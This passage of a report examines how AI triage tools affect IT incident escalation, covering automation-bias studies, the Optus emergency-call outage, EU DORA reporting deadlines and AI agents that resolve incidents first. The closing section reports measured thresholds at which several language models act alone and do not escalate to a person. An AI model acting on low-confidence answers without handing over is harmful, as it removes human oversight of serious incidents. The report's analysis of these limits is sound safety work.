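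| AI agent's verdict | Right answers, unaided | Right answers, with advice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% | No |
| "Malicious", wrong | 52% | 46% | No |
| "Harmless", correct | 65% | 86% | Yes |
| "Harmless", wrong | 83% | 54% | Yes |

Analysts did not simply accept the verdict "malicious", and they spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails than the control group did. The verdict "harmless" influenced them much more. It prevented many false alarms, but when it was wrong, it raised the share of malicious emails that analysts missed from 17 to 46 per cent. At a service desk, the nearest equivalent is a tool that proposes P3 for a ticket belonging to a major incident.

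Each queue contained 20 "harmless" verdicts, of which 19 were correct. Advice on these emails therefore prevented about four false alarms (19 × 0.21) and added about 0.3 misses (1 × 0.29). On these figures, the advice is worth having unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier priority example, a missed major incident was 40 times as bad as a false alarm.

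Bono concludes that analysts need not read the emails that the AI agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes those emails automatically. Under that arrangement, analysts with the AI agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times as many under Bono's most pessimistic assumptions. But analysts who did read the wrongly cleared emails caught 54 per cent of them, and automatic closure would let all of them through.

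The results come from the company that sells the product. The analysts were also new to it, and Bono had told them that its "harmless" verdicts were right 95 per cent of the time. Staff who knew less about a tool's accuracy might trust it more or less than these analysts did.

### When no flag appears

An error of omission can occur without any wrong advice. Suppose the bank gives its duty manager a list of tickets that the tool flags as possibly major, but the list stays empty because none of the fourteen login tickets scores high enough. Without the tool, the manager might have skimmed the queue at nine o'clock and wondered why so many logins were failing.

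An empty list looks the same whether nothing is wrong or the tool has missed something. The manager can only find out by reading the queue, which the list was meant to save them from doing. A wrong suggestion is at least visible, so the manager can question it.

Studies in aviation and in monitoring tasks have found that people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Those systems did not use AI. Bono's trial is indirect evidence about omission, because the analysts saw an explicit verdict of "harmless" with a reason attached. A missing flag may be less persuasive than such a verdict, but it also gives staff no particular reason to look at the ticket.

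Software can also hide the symptoms that would have prompted someone to investigate. Reed gives the example of an autopilot that compensates for a faulty rudder until it reaches its limit and switches off, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that suddenly veers to one side. In IT, a system that adds servers automatically can hide a growing fault in the same way. The engineer on call who gets the alert must then work out both what is wrong and what the automation has already done.

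### Anchoring on a value already filled in

The software has filled in "1" for the number of users affected on a bank's ticket form. A cashier on the phone says that "a couple of us" can't sign in, and the service desk agent changes the figure to 3. If the field had been empty, the agent might have asked how many people work in the branch and whether anyone there could sign in.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures anchoring in an experiment on house prices. It takes the distance between a person's final estimate and the AI model's estimate, and divides it by the true price:

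distance from AI = |final estimate − AI estimate| ÷ true value

A final estimate close to the AI's proposal may only mean that the person would have chosen a similar value anyway. The study therefore also measures how far the final estimate is from the one people made without AI. At the bank, suppose the outage affects 200 people, the form proposes 1, an unaided agent would estimate 40, and an agent who has seen the form enters 5. The final figure differs from the proposal by 2 per cent of the true value (4 ÷ 200) and from the unaided estimate by 17.5 per cent (35 ÷ 200), so the proposal has strongly influenced the agent.

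The house-price study also tested SHAP, a common explanation method that shows how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. On its own, SHAP tended to keep participants closer to the AI model's price, although explaining a price does not make it more accurate.

People may also anchor on their own first impression. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment in which participants saw AI predictions at the start of a task and another in which they saw recommendations after making an initial decision. When they had less time, participants in the first experiment stayed closer to wrong predictions, and those in the second stuck more to their own decisions. None of them were experts in the tasks, but the results suggest that it matters whether the service desk form shows its proposal before the agent has heard the caller's account.

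### Checking less as a tool proves reliable

Complacency develops over weeks or months. When the bank first installed its routing tool, someone read each team's queue every half hour. The tool made few mistakes, so staff began checking only at lunchtime and at the end of the day. On the morning of the login failure, the next check is due at 12:30.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that analysts using CyberAlly, an AI assistant for security teams, at first checked every suggestion by hand. As the assistant proved accurate, they intervened only when they thought it necessary. The study presents this as a success because the assistant freed analysts for harder work, but less checking would also make a rare error harder to catch.

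Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Service desk agents are in this position during an outage, when they answer calls while a tool sorts the tickets.

People may supervise a better tool less. Harvard's D3 research institute describes a study by Dell'Acqua of recruiters who assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with a visibly poor AI model stayed alert, spent longer on each application and learned the model's weaknesses. Those with a better model worked faster and delegated more to it. Dell'Acqua argues that designers should consider how people will react to a tool as well as how accurate it is, though he does not recommend buying worse tools. Moehring similarly says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that the model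 that is best on its own is not obviously the best one for people to work with.

A model's stated accuracy can have a modest effect on how much people trust it. In one experiment that Tajima reviews, participants agreed with a model 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate, and 82 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate. They were lay people predicting the results of speed dates, so they had little expertise of their own to rely on.

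The word "complacency" may unfairly suggest carelessness. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that errors made with computer aids often come from complex ways of deciding under uncertainty, and that they depend on the case, the person's skill and the design of the aid. Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. If a tool is right 98 times in 100 and each check takes two minutes, an analyst spends 100 minutes, on average, to find one error. Most of the errors found will concern minor tickets, but the analyst cannot know in advance which unchecked error belongs to a major incident.

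### The nursing experiment

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published a larger experiment than Bono's in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

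All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied the help from AI:

1. no AI help
2. a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency care
3. annotations that highlighted the relevant data
4. both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

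These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap between participants' average ratings for emergencies and non-emergencies without AI, so they are not error rates. Suppose that, without AI, participants gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and non-emergencies a 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60 per cent would move a rating 1.8 points in the right direction, raising an emergency from 7 to 8.8. A deterioration of 100 per cent would move the rating 3 points in the wrong direction, lowering the emergency to 4, the average for a non-emergency. A deterioration of 120 per cent would lower it to 3.4.

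The figures also describe the two extremes of AI performance, not the average effect, which would depend on how often a tool's predictions were that good or that bad. The researchers thought an average would have hidden the most important result. The AI model struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily alone, and a misleading prediction made nurses get those cases wrong too.

Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers do not attribute the results to laziness or to a deliberate choice to let the AI model decide. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar. According to Rayo, this overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. Participants followed the prediction even when the highlighted data did not support it.

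Accounts differ on what happened when participants saw the annotations alone. Reed, who shows a graph from the study in his talk, says outcomes were better with only the explanation. The researchers write in AI Frontiers that annotations alone had "a similar but dampened effect". If both the gains and the losses were smaller, annotations alone would be safer when the AI model was wrong but less useful when it was right. This reading fits Reed's remark that the graph's lines for annotations alone diverge less. The study does not support a general claim that staff do better when a tool gives reasons and no recommendation.

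### What carries over to IT staff

Few controlled studies cover on-call engineers or service desk staff. Security has more research on triage, but even there, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says few studies examine how displays of confidence affect analysts' decisions to escalate. Besides Bono's experiment, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a randomised trial of an AI agent that optimises access rules, a task further from incident triage.

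Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify simulated alerts with AI recommendations. The recommendations came with different explanations:

| Explanation shown | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Confidence score as a bar or colour | 65% |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% |
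| Confidence score, with reasoning on request | 82% |

Some novices accepted the written reasoning uncritically. Forty-two per cent of participants said they glanced at the confidence display but rarely inspected the details. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did not include a group without AI, so the study can't show whether any version was better than no advice.

Studies of on-call engineers are smaller still. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed eight engineers for eight weeks after an AI agent joined their incident work. The researchers told them they remained the decision-makers, which may have made them more careful than usual. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of a tool that diagnoses faults in cloud software, interviews with six on-call engineers indicated that they verify each suggested command before running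 it. Their own organisation had built the tool, and the researchers warn that this may have made their comments more positive. Their habit is still plausible, because a bad command has immediate consequences, while accepting a suggested P3 rating usually has none that the assessor sees right away.

A department can't measure automation bias just by comparing a tool's suggestions with the final decisions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on an AI companion used by analysts in a security operations centre. The tool's reasoning influenced the analysts, so the researchers could not treat their verdicts as an independent check on its accuracy. If a desk's final priorities match the tool's proposals 97 per cent of the time, the tool may be very accurate, or staff may be accepting whatever it proposes.

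The nursing experiment resembles triage in some respects. Participants judged the seriousness of one case at a time, from imperfect evidence, with a machine's estimate in view. The direction of the effect probably carries over, especially as Bono found a similar pattern among security analysts. The size probably does not, for several reasons:

- Most participants were students. Kücking and colleagues found experienced staff less likely to follow wrong advice, although Morey and his co-authors write that experience does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI error.
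- The patient's data was on the screen, so a careful reader had a chance to spot a bad prediction. A cashier's ticket may contain nothing that contradicts a proposed P3.
- Participants assessed ten separate cases. During an outage, new calls keep arriving, and each one gives staff another chance to notice that the first judgement was wrong.
- A major incident can be spread across many tickets. The experiment did not test whether people could connect several cases.

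### Good advice that staff ignore

Staff also ignore good advice. Even in Bono's trial, analysts rejected 12 per cent of the AI agent's correct "malicious" verdicts. Human-factors researchers call underuse of a reliable aid "disuse", and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. The flagging tool in the section on priority was right about only 14 per cent of the tickets it flagged. A duty manager who has opened 30 false flags that week may well close the next one unread, even if it is for the login outage.

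*ContextBuddy* (2025), which presents a tool for investigating security alerts, warns that experienced analysts who distrust AI may rely on it too little if a system delays its recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues cite evidence that withholding a recommendation until people have made a provisional decision can make them less likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. Delaying recommendations to limit automation bias can therefore also reduce the benefit of a good tool.

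Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment gives the strongest support for AI recommendations in urgent work. They asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other emergency staff to decide, within a time limit, whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Participants made more correct decisions with AI information and recommendations than without AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. A display that only organised the information did not significantly improve their decisions. The difference between the two kinds of help was also not significant, so the experiment does not show that recommendations are better than well-organised information.

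Timing may explain why the wrong recommendations did not do more harm. They appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed an opinion, and often served as a check on it. Some liked this, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance or could bias them. AI help did not slow participants down.

### When advice helps on balance

Bono's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a tool must be to raise a team's recall. Let w be the share of real threats that the tool wrongly clears. If analysts read every email, then:

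recall with advice = (1 − w) × 88% + w × 54%

recall without advice = (1 − w) × 82% + w × 83%

| Threats the tool wrongly clears | Recall with advice | Recall without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 82% |
| 20% | 81% | 82% |
| 40% | 74% | 82% |

The two are equal when w is about 17 per cent. This break-even point is uncertain because the gain from 82 to 88 per cent could be due to chance. If the true gain were zero, any wrong clearances would lower recall. The estimate also assumes that analysts would trust a tool equally whatever its error rate, but they would probably notice if a tool missed 40 per cent of threats.

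The result also depends on which incidents the tool gets wrong. Tajima gives a simple formula for the error rate of a person and a tool together:

team error = reliance × tool error + (1 − reliance) × human error

Reliance is the share of cases in which the person follows the tool. Suppose a department has 20 major incidents a month. Sixteen are obvious from a single ticket, such as a report that the payment system has stopped, and unaided staff miss 20 per cent of them. The other four are scattered across many tickets, like the bank's login outage, and unaided staff miss 25 per cent. Staff follow the tool in 70 per cent of cases. A missed obvious incident results in only 50 lost staff-hours because someone soon notices it, while a missed scattered one results in 400.

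Tool A processes each ticket separately. It misses 5 per cent of the obvious incidents but 75 per cent of the scattered ones. Tool B also groups related tickets, and it misses 5 per cent of the obvious incidents and 10 per cent of the scattered ones.

| | Unaided staff | Staff with tool A | Staff with tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious incidents missed | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Scattered incidents missed | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
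| All major incidents missed | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Staff-hours lost | 560 | 1,036 | 308 |

Tool A raises the team's recall from 79 to 80 per cent but nearly doubles the cost. A manager who looked only at recall would think it was helping. Tool B reduces both misses and cost, even though staff rely on it just as much.

The formula assumes that staff are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. Tool A would do less harm if they caught its mistakes more often than the formula assumes. If they still followed its advice in 70 per cent of the obvious incidents, then under the formula they would have to follow it in no more than about 10 per cent of the scattered ones for the tool to do no net harm compared with working unaided.

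## Service deadlines and the decision to escalate

Staff who doubt a tool's P3 rating still have to decide whether to act on it. At 11:30, the bank's desktop analyst has tested the cashier's computer, found nothing wrong and heard that another branch may have the same problem. The analyst can send the ticket back to the service desk as a P3, which takes a minute, or call the incident manager about a possible outage.

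### What the analyst has to lose

The bank as a whole should prefer the call. At the costs in the earlier priority example, a 2.4 per cent chance of an outage is enough to justify it. But the analyst faces different consequences. If the call is unnecessary, everyone on it will know who made it, and at night it will have woken several of them. If the analyst stays silent and there is an outage, the blame is spread over everyone who handled one of the fourteen tickets, and each of them can show that P3 was the correct priority for that ticket.

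A higher priority also brings shorter SLA deadlines. If the bank counts P1 deadlines from a ticket's arrival, raising the 08:40 ticket to P1 at 11:30 immediately records a missed response, which was due at 08:55, and leaves 70 minutes to restore the service. If it stays a P3, it is on time and has almost two working days left.

An AI-set priority may shift these costs further. Without one, the analyst makes a first judgement. Once the tool has recorded a P3, escalating means overruling an assessment, probably with a written reason, while leaving the P3 alone needs no reason at all. The threshold formula from the section on priority shows the possible size of the effect if the analyst's personal costs replace the bank's. In this invented example, the blame for a miss is worth 50 points, multiplied by the chance that it reaches the analyst:

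| Priority already on the ticket | Cost of a false alarm | Expected blame for a miss | Analyst escalates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 × 20% = 10 | 50% |
| P3, set by the tool | 15 | 50 × 5% = 2.5 | 86% |
| P1, set by the tool | 2 | 50 × 80% = 40 | 5% |

The same mechanism can therefore help junior agents escalate. An agent who would never wake a manager on a hunch may readily do so when the tool has proposed a P1.

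Nobody appears to have tested this argument about incentives at a service desk. The closest support comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor received dosage advice from an AI system and the patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, people were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Giving a password complaint a P3 is the service desk's equivalent of standard care, so an analyst who accepts that priority from an AI system probably has some protection from blame.

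Bono's trial with security analysts only partly fits the argument. The analysts often accepted a wrong "harmless" verdict, as expected under the argument, but a wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect on them. They were also outsiders in an experiment who didn't have to wake a manager or risk their jobs. If people accept a reassuring label even without those pressures, blame may add less to the effect than it appears to in the table.

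Accountability can also make people check more. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Agents may check more if their desk holds them accountable for the final priority rather than for response times.

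### Deciding in a hurry

People in a hurry seem likely to rely more on a tool, since accepting the priority it proposes is efficient. Reed draws on the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who argues that people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency and cannot maximize both.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), participants searched X-ray images of luggage for dangerous items, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds per image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid and some had a less reliable one.

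In one experiment, the aid's advice appeared before people inspected the image, and having less time made decisions worse with or without the aid. In the other, the advice appeared after the inspection but before the final decision, and having less time made decisions worse only for people working without the aid.

Time pressure made participants less accurate without making them more willing to use good advice. If hurried participants had followed the highly reliable aid, their performance would have risen towards the aid's own. This did not happen in either experiment, and participants with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

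Newer studies of AI advice also show no uniform effect. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles and different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kind of help worked best, and people who tended to over-rely on AI used the help differently from others. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, emergency clinicians working under a time limit made better decisions with AI recommendations than without.

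Unlike in triage, everything the participants needed in these tasks was on the screen, and pressure only shortened the time they had to look at it. A hurried service desk agent may have enough time to read a ticket but skip the phone call to a second branch. None of the experiments measured whether people under pressure stop gathering information that isn't on the screen.

### Targets that change the record

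Deadlines can also distort what staff record. The clearest example from IT is still Volvo IT, where some staff paused the deadline countdown by falsely marking incidents as waiting for the user.

Better evidence comes from English ambulance services, which in the early 2000s had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found signs that staff in a third of the ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The trusts also started the clock at different points in a call, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

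That last range shows how much room for judgment there can be in a classification that determines the deadline. It doesn't prove that anyone misclassified calls on purpose, because the trusts may have understood the definition differently. On a service desk, too, the person who ranks a ticket may belong to the team that must meet the resulting deadline.

Letting an AI tool set the first priority could reduce this kind of manipulation, because the tool has no bonus or league table position at stake. If the software also stores its original proposal, a manager can see how often staff lower a P2 to a P3 shortly before a deadline. But a tool trained on past records in which staff had lowered priorities would repeat the pattern, even if nobody intended it. Staff could also still stop the clock, since that doesn't require changing the priority.

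### The Optus emergency-call outage

The Australian telecoms company Optus failed to escalate an outage on 18 September 2025. Its contractor, Nokia, was upgrading a firewall in South Australia, and engineers isolated the equipment without diverting emergency traffic. Ordinary calls soon connected by another route. Of 605 calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, 455 failed to connect, according to AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage. Optus later put the number at two, and coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

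Optus's board commissioned an independent review by Kerry Schott, which the trade newsletter CommsDay described in detail in articles that the telecommunications society TelSoc republished. Optus also gave a Senate committee its own timeline, which appears in Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*. Together they show these warnings, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

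| Time | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes after 00:17 | First alert at Nokia | Engineers put it down to the planned work |
| About half an hour later | Second alert, and automated emails showing more failed calls | Optus opened a ticket and asked Nokia about the upgrade, but nobody investigated |
| After the change | Checks showed failure rates rising | Engineers missed the rise |
| From 10:13 | Five customers reported that they could not reach Triple Zero | The call centre escalated none of the reports |
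| 13:15 | Three calls from the South Australian Ambulance Service | Optus escalated the problem and tested emergency calls |

CommsDay puts the ambulance service's warning at 13:31 instead of 13:15. Either way, Optus declared a major incident at 13:51, more than thirteen and a half hours after the outage began. It confirmed the repair 43 minutes later, at 14:34.

The engineers who saw the first alerts could put them down to the upgrade, since alerts are common during upgrades. Their monitoring also totalled emergency calls nationwide, which hid a failure in a few states. At the call centre in Manila, staff used a script that asked about immediate danger. If a caller was safe but had found that Triple Zero did not work, their answers did not trigger an escalation. One such caller ended up asking for advice on buying a new phone.

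Optus's chief executive said in a statement of 21 September, included in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-090*, that the call centre had "no red flags" to alert it because the company had not detected the network failure. In effect, a customer's report could raise the alarm only if the network's monitoring had already done so, and the monitoring could not detect this kind of failure. Optus has since made escalation compulsory for any customer report of a Triple Zero failure.

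Recorded assessments also played a part. Nokia had classed the change as having "no impact", so the change bypassed a deeper engineering review. The configuration database listed the firewall as low risk, according to *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity. People made these classifications, but as with an AI-set P3, nobody had to give a reason for accepting them.

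Schott blamed carelessness and a failure to follow procedure, and called it astounding that staff could overlook alerts because of the upgrade. Surfing Complexity objects that this judges the engineers in hindsight. Alerts are often ambiguous when they arrive, and the review barely examines why ignoring these seemed reasonable that night. The objection is fair, and it makes the review weaker evidence of why staff did not act, though it is still good evidence of which warnings reached them.

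None of these accounts mentions AI triage, so the outage shows only how escalation can fail without it. A tool that grouped reports might have linked the five customers' calls to the two tickets from the night, but it would have needed access to the call centre's notes in Manila and the engineers' records. A tool that took its priorities from the call centre's script would have ranked all five calls as routine.

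The delays continued after Optus declared the incident. At first, senior staff heard that 10 calls had failed. Nokia's data then showed no failed calls, because the calls had never reached the part of the network that produces the records. By 19:50, Optus had found 100 affected customers, but the corporate affairs chief did not tell the chief executive, and later told the Senate committee she regretted this. Staff making welfare calls heard of the first death at 20:43. The chief executive learned of the deaths at about 07:45 the next morning.

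The government was also slow to learn of the outage. Optus emailed its notices to an address that the communications department had told companies not to use, and understated the problem, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*.

In July 2026, the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), took Optus Mobile to court. It alleges 1,005 breaches of the rules on carrying emergency calls, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 (ACMA, 2026). The court has yet to rule on the allegations, which concern the failed calls, not Optus's internal escalation.

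### AI use that the coordinator did not know about

Escalation can also fail after an incident is declared, if the person in charge doesn't know that the team needs help. This happened in the incident that Reed collected from other specialists, in which code that an AI tool had translated from Java to Go caused a second incident.

The company was moving a service from one programming language to another and was running both versions. The Go version did not handle one unusual case, which left some data untagged. The service's author had left long before. The responders asked the AI tool to copy only the missing feature, but forgot to ask for tests. They then had to deploy the service two or three times and spend days cleaning up. Reed's own estimate of the delay is based on this extra work and is unproven.

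Before AI tools, a team that knew so little Go would have had to ask for an expert, and the coordinator would have learned from the request that the team lacked the skills it needed. The tool let the responders carry on without asking. Reed, who coordinates incidents for a living, is certain that the person in charge would have brought in more people, probably including a Go expert, if they had known about the AI-written code.

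This is one second-hand story, and the person telling it mainly wants engineers to tell the coordinator when they use AI. But the coordinator would have had a wrong idea of what the team could repair by itself even if the translation had worked.

### Reporting deadlines in EU law

Banks in the EU have a second set of deadlines, which start when an incident is classified rather than when a ticket is opened. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to report major technology incidents to their supervisor. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 defines which incidents are major, and Delegated Regulation 2025/301 sets the deadlines.

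An incident is major only if it affects critical services, such as systems that support critical or important functions of the firm. It must also cross at least two of these thresholds:

| Criterion | Examples of what crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of its average daily transactions |
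| Duration | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime of a service that supports critical or important functions |
| Geographical spread | Effects in two or more member states |
| Data losses | Loss of data that harms the firm's business or its compliance with the law |
| Reputation | Media coverage or repeated complaints from clients |
| Cost | More than €100,000 in costs and losses |

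There is one shortcut. A successful malicious intrusion into critical systems that may lead to data losses is major without a second threshold.

The definition also covers repeated small incidents. Those that share an apparent root cause and happen at least twice in six months count as one major incident if they meet the criteria together. A bank can find such a series only if its records list the same cause for each incident, so if a tool suggests a wrong cause and nobody corrects it, the bank could miss a series it should report.

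Once a firm has classified an incident as major, it has to send three reports:

1. an initial notification within 4 hours of the classification, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident
2. an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification
3. a final report within a month of the intermediate report or its latest update

Classifying an incident late can leave less than four hours to notify the supervisor. If a bank becomes aware of an incident at 08:40 on Tuesday and classifies it as major at 08:00 on Wednesday, it has 40 minutes before the 24-hour limit. A firm that classifies the incident after that limit has four hours from classification. This rule is needed because some incidents become serious only on the second or third day, but it gives the bank more time if it classifies the incident at 10:00 on Wednesday than if it does so at 08:00.

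A bank would be unwise to rely on this. The initial notification has to state when the firm detected the incident and when it classified it, so the supervisor can see how long classification took. The Act also requires firms to have early-warning indicators for detecting incidents and procedures for classifying them. A bank whose tool left fourteen tickets at P3 for a day would have to explain why nobody had investigated further.

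### The bank against both clocks

Suppose that the bank in the running example is in the EU, that all its branches are in one country and that the login service supports a critical function. The service fails at 08:40, and engineers need 75 minutes to repair it once someone declares a major incident. By 11:00, the failure has stopped more than 10 per cent of a normal day's transactions. The table compares a declaration at 09:10, when the fourteenth ticket arrives, with one at 12:50:

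| | Declared at 09:10 | Declared at 12:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Service restored | 10:25 | 14:05 |
| Downtime | 1 hour 45 minutes | 5 hours 25 minutes |
| SLA, counted from the first ticket (due 12:40) | Met | Missed |
| SLA, counted from the new P1 record | Met (due 13:10) | Met (due 16:50) |
| EU thresholds crossed | None | Two: downtime at 10:40, transactions by 11:00 |
| Initial notification to the supervisor | Not required | By 16:50, if the bank classifies the incident at 12:50 |

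If the bank counts from the new P1 record, its SLA report will show two successes. The late declaration appears to have left plenty of time because the four hours before it were counted against tickets that were still within their P3 deadlines. No branch could work that morning, but a department that judges its triage by such a report would learn nothing from the outage.

The EU downtime threshold is harder to evade because downtime is measured from when users lose the service, regardless of the ticket records. In this example, the delay in recognising the incident also makes it reportable. If the incident had been declared at 09:10, the repair would have finished 15 minutes before the two-hour threshold.

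The two classifications still need separate decisions. At 09:10 the login failure already qualifies as a P1 under the bank's matrix, but it has crossed none of the EU thresholds. At 11:00 it meets the legal definition of a major incident, even though all fourteen tickets are still P3s. If the bank's compliance staff review only P1s, they will not hear of it until 12:50. A simple timer could alert them earlier by prompting a check, two hours after the first report of any failure in a critical service, on whether users have the service back. But nine of the fourteen tickets do not name the affected service, so the service's own monitoring would have to start the timer.

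## AI agents that handle incidents first

The bank's fourteen tickets waited for hours because nobody connected them, but they stayed open, and a person would eventually have read each one. An AI agent that handles incidents first can close a ticket before anyone has seen it. It reads the ticket, queries other systems, chooses a repair, carries it out and checks the result, and it calls a person only when its confidence is low. This could make a major incident much shorter, because the agent could count failed sign-ins by branch within a minute of the first complaint, but it also means the agent is the first to decide whether anyone else is told about the problem.

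### From suggesting to acting

In October 2026, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks described how its own operations work had changed in two years:

| Start | What the AI does | What people do | Main risk or constraint, according to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Suggests a response to every ticket | Handle every ticket | Understanding and adapting each suggestion takes time |
| Mid-2025 | Responds first to low-risk, predictable requests | Review the output and step in when confidence is low | Reviewers may approve output without checking it |
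| Early 2026 | Plans and tests repairs, closes tickets and learns from the results | Oversee the workflow | The cost of running the models |
| Autumn 2026 | Classifies each request, then repairs the fault or escalates | Observe or support the system, with no routine work on tickets | Deciding when the system needs a person |

Thoughtworks calls the last arrangement "no-human operations". In September 2026, it decided to move all its triage from language models to what it calls decision models, which cost far less to run and classify and decide instead of writing text. They resemble the trained classifiers that many service desks already use for routing, so they may have the same trouble with faults that fit no category.

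The firm does not report how many incidents its AI agents resolved correctly or missed. It also advises companies on this kind of change. Its account is evidence of what a large consultancy is now willing to automate, but it offers little evidence about whether the result is safe.

The software vendor ManageEngine sets narrower limits for its monitoring product Site24x7. According to the technology news site CiOL, the product may restart applications or stop faulty processes by itself, but only using steps that engineers have approved in advance, and only when its confidence in the diagnosis is at least 90 per cent. A person must approve major changes to databases, networks or core software. The product records every action, and customers initially use it for advice alongside their existing monitoring. These are the vendor's claims, and CiOL gives no figures on how often a diagnosis with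 90 per cent confidence is right.

### When to hand over

Whether 90 per cent is cautious depends on what a mistake costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when an AI agent should act on its own answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, C_escalate the cost of involving a person and C_error the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_error, while escalating always costs C_escalate. The AI agent should therefore escalate when

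p < 1 − C_escalate ÷ C_error

This is similar to the rule for flagging a possible major incident, except that here even a justified escalation takes up a person's time.

ManageEngine's threshold is right if a mistake takes up ten times as much staff time as a handover. If a person needs six minutes to take over a ticket, the threshold suits mistakes that take up one staff-hour, such as the unnecessary restart of a minor application. With the same six-minute handover, a missed major incident that takes up 200 staff-hours requires a threshold of 99.95 per cent (1 − 0.1 ÷ 200).

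If an AI agent were 99 per cent sure that each of the bank's fourteen complaints was a local fault, it would handle all of them under the 90 per cent rule. Under the stricter rule, it would pass all of them to a person, along with nearly every other ticket, because even an average ticket has a 0.2 per cent chance of being major. That would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The agent needs better evidence to separate the few dangerous tickets from the rest, such as the number of errors at the login service.

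AI agents also need a separate rule for hierarchical escalation, based on impact, because some incidents must be escalated however confident the agent is. For example, an agent might find that an expired certificate has stopped every branch of a bank from signing in, and be 99 per cent confident that renewing it will restore the service. It may be right to renew the certificate at once, but the incident manager still has to warn users and check whether the bank must notify its supervisor.

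### How language models make the choice

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

The prompt usually included a statistic indicating how reliable the prediction was likely to be, for example that the lender had approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers could then see how often each model escalated at different levels of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and took the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold.

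The last column below applies the formula in reverse. It shows how many times more an error must cost than an escalation for the threshold to be right:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
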